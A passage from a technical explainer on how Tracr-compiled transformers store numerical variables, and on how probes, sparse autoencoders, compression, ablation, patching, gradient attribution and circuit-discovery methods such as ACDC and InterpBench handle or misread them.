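For a token of −2, `positive` is 0, `negative` is 2 and `signed` is −2. Both conversions produce only zero or positive numbers, and `LinearSequenceMap` can output negative ones.

### Numbers that pass the test for 0s and 1s

Numerical aggregates are supposed to average only 0s and 1s, but Tracr's check accepts any number strictly between −1 and 2. Before comparing the values with 0 and 1, the code converts them to integers with Python's `int` function, which drops everything after the decimal point, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 1.5 becomes 1.

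The attention head averages such numbers correctly, but Tracr's list of possible averages is again incomplete. Suppose an s-op can be 0.5 or 1.5 and the maximum length is 2. Tracr lists 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5 as possible averages. If the input contains one of each value, the true average is 1, which is not on the list. An elementwise function that doubles the average then uses 0.75, the nearest listed value, and returns 1.5 instead of 2.

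The optional check is stricter than the compiler here. It compares the actual inputs with 0 and 1 without rounding, so it reports 0.5 as unsupported.

The loophole also offers a much cheaper way to compute the mean of a list. If the numbers run from 1 to 4, the program can divide them by 4 before averaging and multiply by 4 afterwards:

```
scaled  = tokens / 4
average = aggregate(everything, scaled)
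mean    = 2·average + 2·average
```

The scaled numbers are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which all pass the test. For [1, 2, 3, 4], their average is 0.625, and the last line returns 2.5. That line must be a `LinearSequenceMap` because an elementwise function would use the incomplete list. By this analysis, the program needs one attention head and three numerical dimensions, compared with four heads and 11 dimensions for the version with indicators.

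The optional check would report a problem in this program, even though the compiled model should give the right answer. But the program relies on an accident in the code and works only if no later layer applies a discretising MLP to the average. It also fails for negative tokens, which become 0 when the program converts them to numbers.

### Fixes and tests

In June 2025, Tracr's code still had the incomplete list of averages, the misplaced ReLU and the integer conversion. The archived repository is read-only, so corrections are more likely to come from users who modify their own copies. After the first release, vlad m said that the developers had deliberately left out many improvements and were not prioritizing further work on Tracr.

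Users can find most of these errors by comparing the compiled model's outputs with the RASP program's on the same inputs. For small models, they can test every possible input. A model that takes at most five tokens from a four-letter vocabulary has only 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 inputs. Unlike the optional check, this comparison tests the weights, so it would reveal lost negative numbers and missing fractions wherever they change the output.

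## Reading numerical variables from activations

A researcher studying a trained network has no program to compare it with, so they must infer its variables from the activations. A compiled model with its labels removed poses the same problem, except that the researcher can look up the answer afterwards.

Where no study is named, the results below are calculations from Tracr's formulas, not measurements on trained probes or autoencoders.

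### Inspecting the residual stream

Tracr gives each numerical variable its own dimension and stores the value there without rescaling it. For the input "xacx", one of the 14 dimensions of the `frac_prevs` model has the values 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 after the second attention layer. A researcher who tried a few more inputs would soon recognise these as the fraction of tokens so far that are "x".

One-hot variables are also visible, as groups of dimensions in which exactly one entry is 1. A numerical variable that is always 0 or 1 is harder to identify. After the first MLP layer, `is_x` equals `tokens:x` at every position, so either could form a one-hot group with the other token dimensions, and it is impossible to tell from the activations alone which of the two is the numerical variable.

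Lindner and colleagues call this alignment with the axes unrealistic, because it lets people interpret a model just by looking at its residual stream. They suggest rotating the basis if a test needs to hide the variables. A rotation mixes the dimensions of the stream, and the opposite rotation in every layer's input weights undoes the mixing, so the model's outputs stay the same. A 45-degree rotation of just two dimensions already hides the fraction:

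| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| First rotated dimension | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Second rotated dimension | 0 | 0.35 | 0.24 | −0.35 |

Adding the last two rows and dividing by √2 still recovers `frac_prevs`, but the researcher has to find that combination.

*Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a way to find such combinations when a compiled model is available for reference. The method trains GPT-2 to carry out a RASP algorithm, and trains a linear layer to translate GPT-2's residual stream into the compiled model's. To read a one-hot variable, it then takes the largest entry among the variable's dimensions. This step tolerates some error in the translation. If the right value gets 0.8 and another gets 0.2, the reading is still correct. A numerical variable has only one entry, so the method can't correct errors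 this way. If the translation shrinks everything by a fifth, a fraction of 0.5 is read as 0.4, and the mistake can't be detected from the activation.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Lindner and colleagues list probes among the methods that compiled models could be used to test. Researchers often train a linear classifier on one layer's activations and take its accuracy as a measure of how well that layer represents the property. When the property is a number, the result depends heavily on which linear probe they use.

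Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations. It recovers a numerical variable exactly by putting a weight of 1 on the variable's dimension and 0 on the others. Rotating the activations changes the weights, but the fit remains exact. Compression can prevent an exact fit, because no weights can separate two numbers that share a single dimension.

Regression also works on a one-hot variable, because it can weight each dimension by the value that dimension represents. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show which format the model uses.

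A probe can also fit a variable that the model has not yet computed. A probe on the input layer predicts `is_x` perfectly, because `tokens:x` holds the same values. It also partly predicts `frac_prevs`, because the current token counts towards its own fraction. If the inputs have five independently drawn letters, the probe explains 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of the variance at the five positions, an average of about 46 per cent, before the model has moved any information between positions.

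#### Picking out one value

Suppose a numerical variable can be any whole number from 0 to 5, and a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate 3 from the rest. The classifier computes a score ax + b, where x is the variable's value, and predicts 3 if the score is positive. It fails because no straight line is positive at 3 and negative at both 2 and 4. A linear score can separate only the smallest or largest values from the rest, which is also why an attention head cannot match numerical keys.

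High accuracy may hide this failure. If the six values are equally common, the best such classifier always answers "no" and is right 83 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common answer would find no sign of the variable, although the model stores it exactly.

A multi-class linear classifier succeeds on the same activations. It computes one score for each value and picks the highest. These scores work:

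```
score for k = k·x - k²/2
```

At x = 3, the scores for the values 0 to 5 are 0, 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5, so 3 has the highest score. Each score is still a straight line in x, but a different line is highest around each whole number. The score for k, kx − k²/2, equals x²/2 − (x − k)²/2, so the value nearest to x always scores highest.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a study of trained models, matches its probes to the type of variable. It reads nesting depth, a quantity, with ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights), and the bracket on top of the stack, a label, with a multi-class classifier. This is a sensible approach, but either kind of probe would succeed on either of Tracr's formats, numerical or categorical, so a probe's success is weak evidence of how the model stores the variable.

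Probing for a property that groups values together, such as whether a number is even or odd, distinguishes the two encodings better. A linear classifier can do this perfectly with a one-hot variable, by giving opposite weights to the dimensions for even and odd values, but the classifier's accuracy is at most 67 per cent when the variable is encoded as a single number from 0 to 5. The test is reliable only if the probe reads just the variable's own dimensions, because it could otherwise get the answer from another variable in the residual stream.

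#### Counts stored as reciprocals

A counting head first writes 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, and the next MLP layer turns this into w. Between the two layers, the count exists only as a reciprocal, which linear regression reads badly. For widths from 0 to 5, equally weighted, the calculation is:

```
r = 1/(1 + w)                         mean of r = 0.408, mean of w = 2.5
Σ (r - 0.408)²                        = 0.491
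Σ (w - 2.5)²                          = 17.5
Σ (r - 0.408)(w - 2.5)                = -2.575

slope     = -2.575 / 0.491            = -5.24
intercept = 2.5 + 5.24 × 0.408        = 4.64
R²        = 2.575² / (0.491 × 17.5)   = 0.77
```

The best straight line explains only about 77 per cent of the variance in w. Its predictions show where it fails:

| True width | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
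| Reciprocal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.167 |
| Predicted width | −0.60 | 2.02 | 2.89 | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

The line predicts a negative width for an empty selection, and its predictions for widths from 2 to 5 span less than one unit. The fit is worse for longer inputs, explaining 63 per cent of the variance for widths up to 10 and 49 per cent for widths up to 20.

A multi-class linear classifier can still identify every width, because the six reciprocals are distinct points on a line. But the reciprocals for 4 and 5 are only 1/30 apart. For the classifier to favour the right one by 99 to 1, the difference between their scores has to change 30 times as steeply as it would for whole numbers. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so the classifier may confuse large counts even though their activations differ.

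The attention head computes the count, and the MLP only changes how the count is encoded. A researcher who ran regression probes layer by layer might wrongly conclude that the MLP does the counting, because the fit rises from 77 per cent to 100 there.

| Linear probe, values 0 to 5 | One-hot | Number | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the value | exact | exact | 77% of variance |
| Classifier for each value at once | exact | exact | exact, but needs much steeper scores |
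| Classifier for 3 against the rest | exact | fails | fails |
| Classifier for even against odd | exact | 67% correct | 67% correct |

A linear readout can recover the quantity itself unless the model stores its reciprocal. When a variable is stored by magnitude, a linear readout fails only on yes-or-no questions whose answer changes more than once as the variable increases.

### What a zero can mean

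No probe can recover a distinction that the activation doesn't contain, and zero is the clearest case. The value 0 in a numerical dimension can mean at least four things:

| Meaning | Example | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The value is 0, or false | `is_x` at an "a" | the layer that computes `is_x` has run |
| The selector picked nothing | the fraction of "x" among earlier tokens, at the first position | the attention weights, which go to the BOS token |
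| No layer has written the value yet | `is_x` at an "x" before the first MLP layer | later layers hold a 1 there |
| The position is the BOS token's | `is_x` at BOS | `tokens:bos` is 1 |

For the input "xacx", a researcher can read the `is_x` dimension at five positions and at five points in the model (after the input layer and after each of the four layers). Nineteen of these 25 readings are 0. Six of those zeros mean "false", eight come from before the model has computed the variable, and five belong to the BOS token.

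Training a separate probe for each layer avoids confusing a zero with a value that hasn't been written yet. It doesn't distinguish a true zero from an empty selection, because both can occur in the same layer. Another variable can sometimes tell them apart. When a head averages strictly earlier tokens, only the first position selects nothing, so `indices:0` marks the empty case. If the selector depends on the letters, the researcher needs the attention weights or a separate count.

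The one-hot format partly solves the problem because it distinguishes a stored "false" from a missing value. But an empty selection still produces a row of zeros, as does a variable that no layer has computed.

A programmer could avoid the ambiguity by averaging numbers that are never 0. If "x" counts as 1 and every other letter as 0.5, the average lies between 0.5 and 1 whenever the selector picks something. A 0 can then only mean an empty selection or an unwritten value. Tracr accepts these numbers because of the loophole in its test for 0s and 1s.

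### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers must choose a variable before training a probe, but they can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for variables without choosing any in advance. An SAE learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, each multiplied by a coefficient that is usually zero or positive. Researchers then try to interpret each direction, or latent.

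In principle, this suits a numerical variable well, because the latent's direction can match the variable's axis and its coefficient can follow the value. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks trained on physics problems, fixes every direction at length 1 so that all the information about scale is in the coefficient. Without a fixed length, doubling a direction and halving its coefficient would give the same reconstruction, so the coefficient's size would mean little.

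The training objective then distorts the size. Many SAEs have a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this penalty favours smaller coefficients even if the same latents stay active. For a number a on its own axis, the best coefficient z is easy to calculate:

```
minimise (a - z)² + λz
z = a - λ/2    if a is greater than λ/2, otherwise 0
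```

With a penalty λ of 0.1, a fraction of 1/2 becomes 0.45 and 1/3 becomes 0.283. The values keep their order, and a researcher who knew the true scale could add 0.05 back. However, a fraction of 1/20 would become 0, which is another way a zero can arise.

Negative values cause a different problem, because an SAE's coefficients can't be negative. The balance of opening and closing brackets can have either sign, so the SAE can use two latents that point in opposite directions, one for surplus opening brackets and one for surplus closing brackets. A researcher would then find two features for a single variable in the program.

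The penalty can also favor merging two variables into one latent. After the first MLP layer, `is_x`, the program's first computed variable, is 1 exactly when the input token variable `tokens:x` is 1. Two separate latents would have coefficients that add up to 2, while one latent pointing halfway between the axes gives the same reconstruction with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41.

#### Features that are present or absent

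Much of the terminology around SAEs describes features as either present or absent. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the "presence or absence of a single concept". This definition fits `tokens:x` but not `frac_prevs`, where 1/3 and 1/2 are different values of a variable that is present at every position.

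*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a more flexible model, in which a feature can take a range of values and occupy several dimensions. The model still treats a feature as active only when it is nonzero, and assumes that features are rarely active. If the four letters are equally common and the inputs have five tokens, `frac_prevs` is above zero at about 54 per cent of positions, which is too often to fit that assumption well. A fraction of exactly zero also looks the same as an absent feature.

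Researchers often label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For a latent that follows `frac_prevs`, those are positions where every token so far is "x". These would suggest the label "a run of x's from the start", which describes only the top of the scale. Plotting the latent's coefficient over its whole range would give a better label.

#### Tests on compiled models

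Few published studies train SAEs on Tracr models. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) does so for four compiled programs: reversing a list, computing `frac_prevs`, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The study tried to identify the parts of attention heads that each program uses by training an SAE on ten examples, then counting the distinct codes the SAE assigned to each component on normal inputs.

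The area under the ROC curve was 1.0 on all four programs, meaning that every used component ranked above every unused one. But the test was easy, and the paper says that good performance was to be expected. A compiled model has no inputs that switch its algorithm off, so the experimenters made negative examples by corrupting activations directly. They set vectors to zero where a head had nonzero weights and added noise where its weights were all zero. The experiment also didn't test magnitudes, because it located active components without comparing any coefficient with the fraction a head computed.

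Results from another kind of model with a known mechanism suggest that even the directions can be hard to recover. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder, which learns the MLP's mapping from input to output, matched those vectors with an average cosine similarity 52.6 per cent higher than that of an SAE trained on the outputs alone. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two vectors, so this comparison does not test the sizes either.

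### Compressing a compiled model

Real networks probably store more variables than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Lindner and colleagues produced it in compiled models by squeezing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used a single matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the original width and d is the smaller one:

```
writing to the stream:    x W     (D numbers become d)
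reading from the stream:  y Wᵀ    (d numbers become D)
```

Every layer uses the same W. The compiled weights stay frozen, and training changes only W. The loss has two parts with equal weight:

```
loss    = L_out + L_layer
L_layer = Σ over layers (h - ĥ)²
```

L_out compares the outputs of the two models, using squared error for numbers and cross-entropy for categories. L_layer compares each layer's output in the compiled model, h, with the same layer's output in the compressed model, ĥ. This trains the compressed model to reproduce the compiled model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Other weightings of the two terms gave similar results. Each run used 300,000 steps with batches of 256 inputs and took between one and four hours on two CPU cores.

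Each row of W is the direction that stands for one of the original dimensions. When a layer reads dimension i, it receives

```
value read = Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) aⱼ
```

where aⱼ is the value in dimension j. The reading is exact if wᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the directions of all other active variables. Numbers are sensitive to both conditions. A direction of length 0.95 turns every value into 90 per cent of itself, which changes a fraction but leaves the largest entry of a one-hot variable in place if the other entries shrink equally.

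#### From 14 dimensions to six

Lindner and colleagues could reduce the `frac_prevs` model to six dimensions with essentially no loss of performance. Below six, the results got worse.

In a version compressed to eight dimensions, the dot products between the rows of W show what the compression learned. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which the calculation needs, mostly had their own dimensions. The compression discarded `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` and `tokens:c`. The five index dimensions overlapped, as earlier work on superposition would predict, because only one of them is active at a time.

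`tokens:x` and `is_x` also shared part of their space. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the information the two variables have in common, and point out that earlier studies of superposition had not examined variables that depend on one another.

They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. With eight components, PCA did not separate the features the program needs from the ones it ignores. Part of the reason is that an unused feature can vary more than a needed one. With four equally common letters and inputs of five tokens, the unused `tokens:a` has a variance of 0.19, while `frac_prevs`, the model's output, has a variance of 0.09. PCA also depends on units. Storing percentages instead of fractions would multiply the variance of `frac_prevs` by 10,000 without making it more important.

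#### A position that becomes a number

In the second experiment, the compressed version of `sort_unique`, the program that moves each token to its one-hot `target_pos`, sorted with nearly perfect accuracy. But the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled model stayed at about 0.8, well below 1.

Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`. The compressed model seems to have replaced the one-hot vector with a single dimension that holds the position as a number. (One sentence in the paper attributes the single dimension to the compiled model, but the surrounding text shows this is a slip.) W can make this change without altering any other weights. If W places the directions for positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 along one line at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3, it turns a one-hot vector into a magnitude as soon as a layer writes it.

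The explanation leaves a puzzle, because an attention head cannot match a single number against an index. The next head must therefore use something besides `target_pos`. One candidate is the reciprocal that the counting block leaves in the stream. Together, a count w and its reciprocal are enough to select index i:

```
score = -(i + 1)²/(1 + w) - (1 + w)
```

For index 2, the scores for widths 0 to 4 are −10, −6.5, −6, −6.25 and −6.8, which correctly peak at width 2. Overlap with the original token values might also work. Lindner and colleagues infer the numerical code from the layer outputs and don't establish how the head reads it.

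### Is the mechanism still known?

The compiler's dimension labels describe exactly what the weights of a newly compiled model store, but they may not be exact after compression. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback, because "the compiler's annotations no longer serve as the exact ground truth". If an interpretability tool reported that the compressed sorting model stores target positions as numbers, it would probably be right, but an evaluation based on the compiler's labels would count this as a mistake. Lindner and colleagues also see an opportunity, since such differences may reveal which codes are natural for networks.

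Cosine similarity, which revealed the change, can miss errors in numerical variables because it ignores vector length. The second attention layer of `frac_prevs` writes to only one dimension, so if a compressed model wrote 1/4 there instead of 1/2, the similarity would still be 1. The squared difference in L_layer would detect the error, so it is the safer check for numerical variables.

Even on an uncompressed model, success is weak evidence that a tool works. Lindner and colleagues advise treating such tests as a "minimum bar", because a tool might rely on the neatly separated axes of compiled models and fail on real ones.

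To make its models more realistic, InterpBench, a later collection of test models, instead trains new transformers to match the circuits of Tracr models and penalises contributions from components outside those circuits, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes. The paper uses 84 of these circuits and labels 163 components with the RASP variables they implement. These labels identify which component computes a variable but, unlike Tracr's, don't specify the variable's axis or units.

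Changing how a variable is encoded also affects methods that compare whole models. A linear map can convert a one-hot variable to a number exactly, but a linear map from the number back to the one-hot variable recovers only 1/(k − 1) of the one-hot variance when the k values are equally common. For six values, that is 20 per cent. Two models that run the same algorithm with different encodings can therefore score as dissimilar on a linear measure.

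Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested such a measure on six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They generated 100 variants of each program's model, then measured how well linear similarity could tell the groups apart. A score close to 1 means that it cannot distinguish the models. Variants of the same program scored high, the four programs based on sorting averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting programs averaged 0.01 with the two based on counting. The measure therefore separated the broad families of algorithm, but the scores don't measure how much of the difference between two programs comes from how they store their variables.

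Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, tested whether a compiler's directions stand out from others by their effects. He compiled two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b" and studied four intermediate variables. For each one, he compared the pair of directions assigned by the compiler with 500 random pairs, measuring how well changes along each pair explained the effect of removing the variable. The compiler's pair left essentially no error, while the best random pairs left 0.9 to 5.8 per cent and typical ones about 60 per cent. At the final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. Each variable in this test had two directions, which fits a one-hot true/false value, so the result doesn't extend directly to numbers on a single axis.

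## Intervening on numerical variables: ablation, patching and gradients

A probe can find a variable in a network's activations that the network never uses. To learn whether a variable matters, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. They have three main techniques:

- Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the activation's mean over a dataset, to remove the information it carries.
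- Activation patching replaces the activation with the one that the same component produces on another input.
- Gradient-based attribution estimates the effect of a replacement from the slope of the output, without carrying the replacement out.

Ablation, patching and gradients affect a number differently from a one-hot vector. Unless a study is named, the results below are calculated from Tracr's formulas at the default exactness of 100.

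### Zero ablation writes a value

Zeroing a one-hot vector leaves later selectors with nothing to match and later lookup tables with no entry to select. If a numerical variable is zeroed, later layers read it as the number 0 and process it like any other value.

The counting head is a clear example. It writes 1/(1 + w) for a count of w, and a discretising MLP turns this reciprocal back into the count. If the maximum length is 5, the smallest reciprocal the MLP expects is 1/6, which stands for a count of 5. Zero ablation gives the MLP a 0, which is below all its thresholds, so the MLP outputs 5. A causal model that counts "x" in "xacx" then computes:

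| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's normal output | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Normal count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Head's output after zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count after zero ablation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For any maximum length up to 99, a researcher who tries to delete the count sets it to its maximum instead. For longer maximum lengths, 0 lies on a ramp of the MLP, so the count falls short of the maximum.

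Zero ablation can also fail to reveal that the model needs a component. Consider a model that reverses strings of up to five letters, using a counting head to find the length. When that head is ablated, the length is always computed as 5, so the model still reverses five-letter strings correctly and the head looks unnecessary. But on "abcd", the first position has no letter to read, and the other three hold "d", "c" and "b", each one place too late.

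In the program for balanced parentheses, a balance of 0 passes both tests, so zeroing the balance variable makes a model compiled for up to seven tokens accept every string, including "())(". If the test set contained only balanced strings, the ablation would change no answers. A useful test set has to include inputs whose true value differs from the value that a zero activation represents.

### Means and values from other inputs

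Mean ablation often writes a number that the program never produces. Suppose the counts from 0 to 5 are equally common. The mean of their reciprocals is 0.408, which is not the reciprocal of any count plus one. A discretising MLP usually moves such an input to the nearest value it knows. Here the mean also falls just inside a ramp, which starts at 0.407, so the result lies between two counts:

| Intervention on the counting head | Number the MLP receives | Count it outputs |
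|---|---|---|
| None, for a true count of 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 5 |
| Mean ablation, counts 0 to 5 equally common | 0.408 | 1.83 |
| Mean ablation, only counts 0 and 5, equally common | 0.583 | 1 |
| Patching from an input with a count of 3 | 1/4 | 3 |

The average count is 2.5 in both mean ablations, but neither produces 2.5. In the second, the model outputs a count that never occurs in the dataset. The result also depends on the format, because averaging reciprocals is not the same as averaging counts.

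Mean ablation works better when only linear operations follow. In `pair_balance`, for example, replacing one of the two fractions with its mean gives the average output for the current value of the other fraction.

Patching avoids these problems because it uses a number from a real run. If a researcher takes the counting head's outputs for "axxx" and inserts them into the run on "xacx", the MLP receives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, the correct running counts for "axxx".

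Patching only one of two related variables can still create an impossible combination. After two tokens, the fraction of opening brackets is 1 for "((" and the fraction of closing brackets is 1 for "))". If we patch the opening fraction from the first string into the run on the second, the balance becomes 1 − 1 = 0. Later layers then treat the string as balanced at that point, although no string can consist entirely of opening brackets and also entirely of closing ones. Patching the balance itself avoids this mismatch.

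### Why the gradient is zero

Patching every component of a large network takes many runs. Gradient-based attribution is cheaper because it assumes that the output F changes in a straight line as an activation moves from x to x′:

```
estimated effect = (x' - x) · dF/dx
```

This assumption fails badly for a discretising MLP. The MLP builds each step from two hidden units, aₖ = ReLU(L(x − tₖ) + 1) and bₖ = ReLU(L(x − tₖ)), where tₖ is the threshold. Their slopes are:

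| Position of x | Slope of aₖ | Slope of bₖ | Slope of aₖ − bₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the ramp | L | 0 | L |
| Above the threshold | L | L | 0 |

Only ramps contribute to the slope of the whole layer:

```
dF/dx = L · (sum of f(vₖ₊₁) - f(vₖ) over the ramps that contain x)
```

If neighbouring values are at least 2/L apart, no known value lies inside a ramp, so the slope at every known value is 0. Replacing a count of 1 with a count of 2 moves the head's output from 1/2 to 1/3. The gradient estimate of the effect is (1/3 − 1/2) × 0 = 0, but the count rises by 1. By the chain rule, every earlier component that affects the output only through this MLP also has an estimated effect of 0.

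When the values are too close together, the estimate is too large instead. The reciprocal for a count of 7 lies on a ramp with a slope of −100. Replacing it with the reciprocal for a count of 2 gives an estimated effect of (1/3 − 1/8) × (−100), or −20.8. The numerical output actually falls from 6.89 to 2, a change of −4.89.

#### Integrating along a path

Integrated gradients, a refinement of this method, adds up the slope along the whole path from x to x′. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total is exactly F(x′) − F(x). The path from 1/2 down to 1/3 crosses one ramp, which is 0.01 wide and has a slope of −100, so the integral gives the correct change of +1.

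In practice, software averages the slope over a limited number of points. With a point in the middle of each tenth of the path, one of the ten lands on this ramp, and the estimate is (−100/10) × (1/3 − 1/2), or 1.67. On the longer path from 1/2 to 1, which changes the count from 1 to 0, all ten points miss the ramp and the estimate is 0 instead of −1.

The points are sure to hit every ramp if they are no further apart than the ramp is wide. This takes 17 points for the first path and 50 for the second. A larger exactness parameter requires more points because it makes the ramps narrower.

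#### Other sources of misleading slopes

Gradients work well when a head averages numbers. If a head averages `is_x` over k positions, changing one value from 1 to 0 lowers the mean by exactly 1/k, as the gradient predicts.

Gradient-based estimates work badly for the attention scores that determine which positions a head selects. At the "a" in "xacx", `frac_prevs` attends to the first "x" and the "a" with weight 1/2 each, and the slope of the output with respect to the score of the "x" is 1/4. Deselecting the "x" lowers its score by 100, so the estimated effect is −25, although the fraction can fall only from 1/2 to 0. If a head copies from a single position, its attention weight there is almost exactly 1 and the slope is almost exactly 0. This problem affects categorical variables as much as numerical ones.

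The layer that computes `is_x` makes attribution depend on the direction of the change. At an "x", the hidden unit is 1 and the slope correctly predicts what happens if the letter changes to "a". At an "a", the ReLU's input is exactly 0, and standard software sets the ReLU's slope to 0 at that point. The estimated effect of changing "a" to "x" is therefore 0, although `is_x` rises to 1.

The choice of metric can also make the gradient zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When a researcher compares a model with itself, KL divergence is at its minimum, so all its gradients are zero. The squared error of a compiled model has nearly the same problem because the model's answers are already correct.

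### Circuit discovery on compiled programs

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. It consists of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, called edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the activation on each edge with either zero or an activation from another input, and removes the edge if this has little effect.

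"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two earlier methods that use gradients. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible without changing the output much. Head importance scoring uses the slope estimate above and averages its absolute value over a dataset.

The tests included two Tracr programs: `frac_prevs`, which has numerical variables, and a list-reversal program, which has categorical output. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for identifying edges, where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives about 0.5.

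| Method | Fraction, patching | Fraction, zero | Reverse, patching | Reverse, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Head importance scoring | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

ACDC found both circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero, but did badly when it patched them. This is surprising, since patching is the more reliable way to change a numerical variable.

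Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the difference to the reference circuit. In the fraction program, the averaging head reads each token's position directly from the input layer. Positions are the same for every input, so patching them changes nothing. Zeroing them makes all the head's attention scores equal, so for "xacx" it outputs 2/5 at every position. Conmy and colleagues include the edge that carries positions to this head in their reference circuit, so patching cannot reproduce that circuit however well the search works.

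Miller and colleagues then used a reference circuit containing only the edges that matter under patching. They also adapted the two gradient-based methods to test edges instead of whole components. After these changes, all three methods scored perfectly on both programs.

Their explanation may be incomplete. Conmy and colleagues say they randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs so that the search would find components that depend only on position. This should have made the disputed edge visible to patching, but ACDC still scored only 0.679.

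The edges that carry the fraction itself are easy to find with either kind of replacement. One pair of inputs that Miller and colleagues list is "yxzxw" and "zwwyx":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fractions for "yxzxw" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Head's output patched from "zwwyx" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 0.130 |
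| Head's output set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.154 |

Both inputs in the example pair for the reverse program have five tokens. The counting head outputs 1/6 for each, so patching it has no effect. Patching between inputs of different lengths would show that the program uses this number.

#### What a perfect score measures

An AUC of 1 means that a method has found the right components according to a particular reference circuit, but not that it has identified what they compute. The score is the same whether a researcher interprets a counting head's output as a count, a reciprocal or a yes-or-no signal. Conmy and colleagues came closer to testing this when they applied ACDC to individual neurons and dimensions of the residual stream. On the fraction program, ACDC kept only dimensions that the program uses, but a researcher still has to work out what each number means.

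Tests on these two programs also cannot show the effect of zero gradients in discretising MLPs. The fraction program has no active MLP after its averaging head, so the slope gives the correct effect of changing `is_x` from 1 to 0. The reverse program has a discretising MLP for the length, but the length doesn't change when all inputs are equally long. Head importance scoring could therefore work on both programs and still give a counting head a score of 0 in a program that outputs counts. Testing a compiled counting program on inputs with different counts would show this failure.

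The perfect scores in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* are even weaker evidence. The method looks for codes that the autoencoder assigns to a component on normal inputs but not on negative examples. To make the negative examples, the experimenters zeroed the vectors that each program uses and added noise to the ones it doesn't.

With this procedure, the method only has to detect a difference that the experimenters created from the known weights. A component in use varies on normal inputs but is constant on negative examples, so most of its codes appear only on normal inputs. An unused component is constant on normal inputs and varies on negative examples, so it has few such codes. On three tasks in trained language models, where the negative examples were real text, the same method scored between 0.83 and 0.92 for identifying heads.

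### InterpBench

Compiled models are also unusually easy to search because most of their weights and activations are zero. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides more realistic trained transformers with known circuits. Of its 86 models, 85 are based on Tracr programs, and the main evaluation used 16 of those. For the fraction program, the new model's weight distribution was much closer to that of an ordinary trained network (KL divergence 0.16) than the compiled model's was (6.87).

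Training matches each component of a compiled model with one or more components of a new transformer. It patches the matching components in both models, using the same pair of inputs, and rewards the new model for giving the same output as the compiled one. It also patches components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the new model's output. Gupta and colleagues continued training until the main models passed both tests on all validation examples.

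Only two of the 16 programs, the fraction program and `pair_balance`, have numerical outputs. An intervention counts as changing their output if it shifts the number by at least 0.05. Different correct answers at the k-th position are at least 1/k apart, so this threshold detects every change from one correct answer to another in inputs of up to 20 tokens.

| | Fraction | `pair_balance` | 14 categorical programs |
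|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one component outside the circuit: patching | 9% | 0% | at most 4% |
| Same, mean ablation | 9% | 0% | at most 4% |
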